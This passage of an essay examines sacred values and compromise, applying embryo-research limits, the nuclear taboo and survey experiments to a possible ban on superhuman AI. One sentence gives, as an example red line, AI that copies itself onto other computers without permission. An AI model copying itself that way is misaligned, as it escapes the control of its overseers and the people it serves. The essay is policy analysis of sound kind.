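The peace video reliably made people think that conflicts can change, but it increased support for concessions in just two of the four experiments. Shulman and colleagues suggest that it works best when violence is moderate, since people feel little urgency in quiet times and little optimism during a war. That explanation fits their results, but with only four experiments, many others would too.

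Making the comparison with Northern Ireland explicit didn't increase support for concessions. In the third experiment, some participants first read a blog post, supposedly by a rabbi, about what Israelis could learn from Northern Ireland. Their support for concessions was 4.21, barely above the 4.14 among people who watched the tourism video. In the fourth, some participants read before the video that people often compare the two conflicts, and they were also no more supportive than the tourism group. Shulman and colleagues think an explicit comparison may make people defensive or stop them from drawing the conclusion for themselves.

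Someone who wanted an AI treaty could therefore show people how the United States and the Soviet Union came to limit their nuclear missiles, without mentioning AI. The effect would probably be modest. The video tended to change beliefs less among right-wing Israelis, who most needed persuading, than among left-wing ones. The researchers also didn't identify which participants were absolutists, and people can believe that a conflict can end without being willing to give up something sacred to end it.

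### A line at 14 days

One of the most successful compromises in a moral dispute over science concerns research on human embryos. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, scientists could study embryos in the laboratory. Some people believed an embryo had the same right to life as a child, while others thought research that could treat infertility and disease was plainly worthwhile. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which in 1984 recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

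The committee chose 14 days for a biological reason. At about day 15 a groove called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. People who cared about when an individual begins could therefore see some sense in the limit. It was also easy to enforce, because checking it only required counting days.

The limit won enough support to pass even though the two sides still disagreed. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and the Catholic Church still does. But opponents who thought the limit far too permissive could at least point to something the law forbade.

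The 14-day rule also hardly restricted scientists at first, because in the 1980s nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for anything like two weeks. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped, as the rule required. Pressure to change it then grew quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a new limit of 28 days. Scientists had also begun growing structures from stem cells that closely resemble embryos, and the 1990 law made no provision for them.

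To supporters of research, a limit that lasted more than 30 years before coming up for review is a success, but to someone who thought it marked a moral boundary, it looks like a promise that scientists kept until it became inconvenient. The compromise may have depended on each side understanding the limit differently, as with the emperor of Japan, and the difference became obvious only when scientists became able to reach the limit.

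For superhuman AI, this history suggests setting a limit before anyone can reach it. A cap on the computing power used in training resembles the 14-day rule, because inspectors can count calculations much as they count days. It also has the same weakness, since more efficient methods let developers build an equally capable system with less computing power. A limit on abilities would track the danger more closely, but testers would have to recognise the abilities in time. The parties could also agree in advance when to review the limit and what evidence would justify moving it, which might make a later change look less like a betrayal. However, AI companies could gain trillions of dollars by crossing the limit, an incentive embryologists never had, so a company that obeyed it while it was out of reach might break it once it could.

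### Six ways to frame the AI dispute

The table compares six framings now in use. None of the evidence in the last column comes from an experiment on superhuman AI.

| Framing | What it leaves to negotiate | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Definitions and exemptions | None; inference |
| Ban until stated conditions are met | The conditions, and who judges them | Historical cases of postponed goals |
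| Red lines on specific abilities | Which abilities, and how to test for them | The 14-day rule |
| Pacing | How fast, and for how long | None; inference |
| Race with China | Little at home, but possibly a verified halt by both countries | A survey in which people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more |
| Sharing the gains | Tax rates, dividends and ownership | Experiments on material offers in other conflicts |

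A ban until stated conditions are met probably has the best chance of keeping bargaining possible, because people who expect the conditions never to be met and people who expect to meet them soon can both support it. It works only if somebody can tell when the conditions have been met. The vagueness of "broad scientific consensus" helps attract signatures but wouldn't reassure a company, so negotiators would have to replace it with specific tests and a named body to judge them.

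Red lines narrow the dispute differently, by forbidding specific things. A government might ban AI that copies itself onto other computers without permission, for example, but leave medical research alone. People with firm principles may accept this, as the nine-country survey on military AI suggests. But people would argue over the technical details of each line, and a company could obey all of them while getting closer to superhuman AI.

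Pacing turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, which is easier to compromise on. It should appeal to the majorities in both American parties who think AI is developing too quickly. It won't satisfy Stop AI, because a slower route still leads to superhuman AI. Companies might also call a delay "pacing" when it is too short to change anything, which would give opponents reason to distrust the next offer.

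Describing AI as a race with China makes compromise at home look like helping a rival, but it still leaves room for a halt that binds both countries. Treaty advocates could therefore talk about how to check what China is doing, instead of telling people not to worry about China.

Sharing the gains is the easiest framing to bargain over, but also the most likely to offend if the public receives money only in exchange for its consent. How the money arrives may matter too. After the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, villagers told Atran and Axelrod that the American supplies dropped from military helicopters, with prominent aid-agency signs, were an attempt to buy their support. But they praised the Cuban doctors who treated people in remote villages and left without making speeches. An AI dividend paid as an ordinary tax credit might cause less resentment than one bearing a company's logo.

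Researchers could compare these framings by adapting the experiment on hiring algorithms. They would randomly assign people to read one of the six framings or a neutral description, then measure moral conviction and willingness to compromise in a game with real payoffs. Detecting an effect on compromise as small as the one Kodapanakkal and colleagues found would take about 610 people per group, or roughly 4,300 in all. They should recruit both supporters and opponents of superhuman AI, because a framing that makes one side more willing to compromise but angers the other would not help a negotiator.

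## Is it sometimes better that a line cannot be traded?

It is sometimes better that a line cannot be traded, because people who refuse to trade can get better terms and are harder to wear down with a series of small requests. But refusing can harm what they care about. It works best when everyone can tell where the line is and who has crossed it. The best-known test case is the norm against using nuclear weapons, and scholars still disagree about whether that norm or fear of retaliation has restrained leaders since 1945.

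### How refusing to bargain can pay

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to compromise. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

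A sacred value can replace the bet, because someone who would be ashamed to sell at any price doesn't need a contract to hold firm, as long as the other side believes the shame is real.

The tactic can also wreck a deal. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or fight, and fighting is worth $30 to each. If one commits to taking $65, the other does better with the remaining $35 than with a fight. If both commit to $65, they fight. Suppose two flexible players would split the money equally, and q is the probability that the rival has committed. Committing pays when

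65(1 − q) + 30q > 50(1 − q) + 35q

which is true whenever q is below 75%. Both players may therefore commit and end up with $30 each instead of $50. The same thing could happen if campaigners vowed never to accept superhuman AI and its supporters vowed never to accept limits on research.

A commitment is also worth little if the other side is happy without a deal, as AI companies are while Stop AI refuses to negotiate.

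### Small steps and false exceptions

Simple lines are easier to keep to. Schelling pointed out that two enemies can both follow a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

Suppose regulators capped the computing power a developer could use, but raised the cap by 10% each month because each increase looked harmless. After two years the developer could use almost ten times as much. If regulators could measure the risk of each increase, they would know when to stop. But they may not be able to measure it, and the developer would have a strong motive to understate it.

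A rule without exceptions can therefore be safer than judging each case, even when some exceptions are justified. Imagine that one request in 20 to cross a line is justified, and that approving it would save 100 lives. Approving any of the other 19 would cost 1,000 lives. Officials recognise the good request but wrongly approve a fraction e of the bad ones. For every 20 requests, allowing exceptions saves 100 lives and costs

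19 × 1,000 × e

If officials wrongly approve more than about 0.5% of bad requests, or one in 190, they would save more lives by refusing every request. If a mistake killed only 100 people, that threshold would rise to one in 19. So the case for an absolute line is strongest where mistakes are disastrous and the people asking for exceptions are persuasive.

### Did a taboo restrain nuclear powers?

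Countries built about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the first seven decades of the nuclear age but have used only two in war, both in 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. In her account, the anti-nuclear movement and governments without the bomb built up the taboo during the early Cold War. She describes it as a bright line, because any use would put the world in a new and unpredictable situation.

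The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, although none of its opponents on the battlefield had any. Notes of a 1953 National Security Council meeting record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Their wish to destroy it suggests that it limited what they could do.

A rival explanation is deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. North Korea and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union. Iraq had no such protection in 1991, but Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. So leaders had practical reasons for restraint in each war. No nuclear-armed country has yet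 faced the hardest test, a choice between using its weapons and being destroyed.

### Would the public break the taboo?

Surveys suggest that many Americans would approve of using nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked people about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, about half did.

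People who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly afraid of setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. That fear is about consequences, but it is also a reason to refuse every exception, so a person can hold an absolute line without regarding it as sacred.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. A representative sample of Americans read a mock news story in which Iran had attacked a US warship and an American invasion had stalled. They chose between continuing the invasion, which would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, and bombing an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the share of people who preferred each kind of strike.

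| Type of strike | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |

About 59% of respondents said they would support the president's decision to order a nuclear strike, whichever death toll they had read. Sagan told Stanford News in *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) that public support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

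The first two strikes kill the same number of people, so the 11-point gap between them is the best measure here of aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. Some aversion exists, but the gap would be much larger if most people held a taboo.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the same scenario but varied how many American soldiers would die in the invasion. They surveyed 2,957 Americans online in autumn 2024. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths, and 50% when the invasion would kill 40,000 soldiers. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

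Different people read each version, but they were assigned at random, so the figures give a rough estimate of how many people would trade. For the smaller strike, about 14% would use the bomb without being told it would save soldiers, and another 36% would use it if it saved enough of them. The remaining half refused even to save 40,000, and they presumably include both absolutists and people who would accept at a higher number. So up to half of this sample may have held something like a taboo. The sample had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans but wasn't representative of the country in other ways.

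Slovic and colleagues also tested whether adding a worse option would make the smaller strike look acceptable. After people had considered the strike that would kill 100,000, the researchers offered them a choice between that strike, one that would kill 2 million, and the invasion. Total support for using a nuclear weapon barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%, but 11.6% of those who had chosen the smaller strike switched to the larger one. This suggests that the worse option persuaded few new people to support a nuclear strike, but led some who already supported one to accept far more deaths.

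Some people outside the United States are also open to nuclear use. In experiments Joshua Schwartz ran in the United States and India and describes in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of participants supported it. They were no less supportive when an allied country would carry out the attack instead of their own.

Tannenwald's argument is mostly about leaders, and these surveys are better evidence about the public. Survey respondents don't have to order a nuclear strike or face the world's reaction afterwards. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran. Washington Monthly adds that foreign-policy experts would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously proposed a nuclear strike, but people in Sagan's experiments heard no such warnings. A ban on superhuman AI might likewise depend less on public opinion than on whether officials and engineers would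 refuse to help break it.

### What a refusal can cost

Jonathan Baron helped develop the idea of protected values and is also one of the main critics of people who hold them. If a value can never be traded, even a tiny gain in it must outrank any gain in anything else, so a decision that respects the value can leave everyone worse off, even by the standards of the person who refuses the trade.

A vaccine problem that Baron devised with Ilana Ritov shows how refusing to trade a line can lead to more deaths. A disease will kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but would kill some children, and many people reject it even when it would kill fewer than the disease. If the vaccine killed five in every 10,000, then among a million children it would kill 500, while the disease would kill 1,000 if they went unvaccinated. A person who refuses to vaccinate them, believing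 that nobody may ever cause a child's death, would let 500 more children die.

An absolute ban on superhuman AI could fail in the same way. Imagine that a secret project abroad carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that a carefully supervised system could reduce this to 2% while adding a 1% risk of its own. Refusing to build the supervised system would mean accepting a 5% risk instead of about 3%. But any developer who wanted to go ahead would have an incentive to claim to be in this situation, and regulators might approve many false claims for each true one. Whether Baron's objection defeats the ban depends on how well regulators could tell the true claims from the false ones.

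Absolute values can also stop people from looking at new evidence, and Sloman offers himself as an example. He thinks manufacturers should soon make only electric cars, and he values cutting fossil-fuel use so highly that he no longer believes in considering other material consequences. If another policy turned out to protect the climate better, he might not notice. He also admits he would not want voters to decide the matter.

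Sloman describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta that found a similar effect in other people. Students read either absolutist or consequence-based arguments on issues such as gun ownership. The absolutist arguments didn't change their opinions, but made them more likely to say an issue was too important for normal democratic politics. That effect would be a problem for the October 2025 petition, which makes public support one of its conditions for lifting a ban.

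Sloman thinks that good citizens need a few sacred values, such as avoiding harm to others, but that people should discuss most policies in terms of their consequences.

### Should people moralize AI?

Most opponents of certain AI products say no benefit would change their minds. In June 2026, two of the researchers who had found this began arguing publicly about whether such opposition is good. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) appeared on the blog of Oldemburgo de Mello's supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, who complained in his introduction that people hold strong opinions about AI that they sometimes refuse to question.

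In the comments, Inzlicht wrote that people should moralize as little as possible, and that any moral views they hold should respond to evidence. He accepts that fixed moral rules are sometimes necessary but thinks they easily lead people astray. For example, evidence that homosexuality harms nobody can't refute a fixed rule that it is an abomination.

Oldemburgo de Mello wanted critics to take part in research and in drafting rules, without asking them to give up their moral views. Her reason was that companies have money and lobbyists, while their moral critics have little power. Companies and policymakers can easily dismiss critics who get their facts wrong, but they find it harder to ignore a law, such as the one that led TikTok to shut down briefly in the United States in 2025.

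Some readers thought this put the blame in the wrong place. One argued that people turn to moral language after AI companies have failed to offer them "a table worth sitting at". When the Pope raised concerns about AI, this reader wrote, prominent commentators treated them as a play for status or a distraction from the dangers of government, and none answered his question. The reader proposed better forums, such as a meeting at the Vatican where the AI researcher Chris Olah openly disagreed with the Pope and nobody walked out. Another reader pointed out that the moralization studies had not compared critics with companies, so they couldn't show that it is harder to get critics to negotiate than to get companies to put responsibility before profit.

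The second objection is right about the evidence, because the studies measured what opponents think and do, not how companies respond to them. The first objection is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning critics to a meeting where a company had to answer their questions or to one where it only gave a presentation, then asking them whether any benefit could change their minds.

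Inzlicht also assumes that AI is "normal technology". If AI is like earlier technologies, society can usually correct its mistakes, so it makes sense to stay open to evidence about each product. But if superhuman AI could kill everyone, there might be no chance to learn from the first mistake. In a follow-up essay in August, Oldemburgo de Mello accepted that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable and asked whether it is.

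People who hold an absolute view can still contribute to policy. Three members of the British committee behind the 14-day limit on embryo research opposed all such research, but they helped examine the question. A campaigner who thinks nobody should ever build superhuman AI can likewise help design the inspections that would enforce a ban.

### Where an absolute line on AI might work

A ban on superhuman AI would be harder to maintain than the line against nuclear use, because it is less clear. Everyone knows what counts as dropping a nuclear bomb, but people use "superhuman AI" for systems with very different abilities, so a developer could approach the line while insisting it was still far away. An absolute ban would need a definition that inspectors could apply before a system was finished.

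Breaches would also be harder to detect than a nuclear attack, because a company might train a dangerous system without outsiders learning what it could do. By the time they found out, it might be too late to respond. The line would therefore have to come earlier, perhaps as a cap on the size of training runs. But a cap would also forbid some harmless systems, which strengthens Baron's objection. Refusing every exception would be unwise if the line blocked many useful systems and few dangerous ones.

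Being able to revise the line matters most if it turns out to be in the wrong place. Governments could agree to change a ban in response to evidence of safety, but not in exchange for money. For instance, they could let an independent body review the ban every five years and forbid changes between reviews. The reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome. Negotiators could then truthfully tell companies that they could not grant exceptions, which would preserve much of the advantage Schelling described.

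Fixed reviews could also lead to preventable deaths by delaying superhuman AI. If it would prevent 6 million deaths a year, as assumed earlier, and we count only people now alive, a five-year wait for a review would be worthwhile only if refusing earlier exceptions reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.
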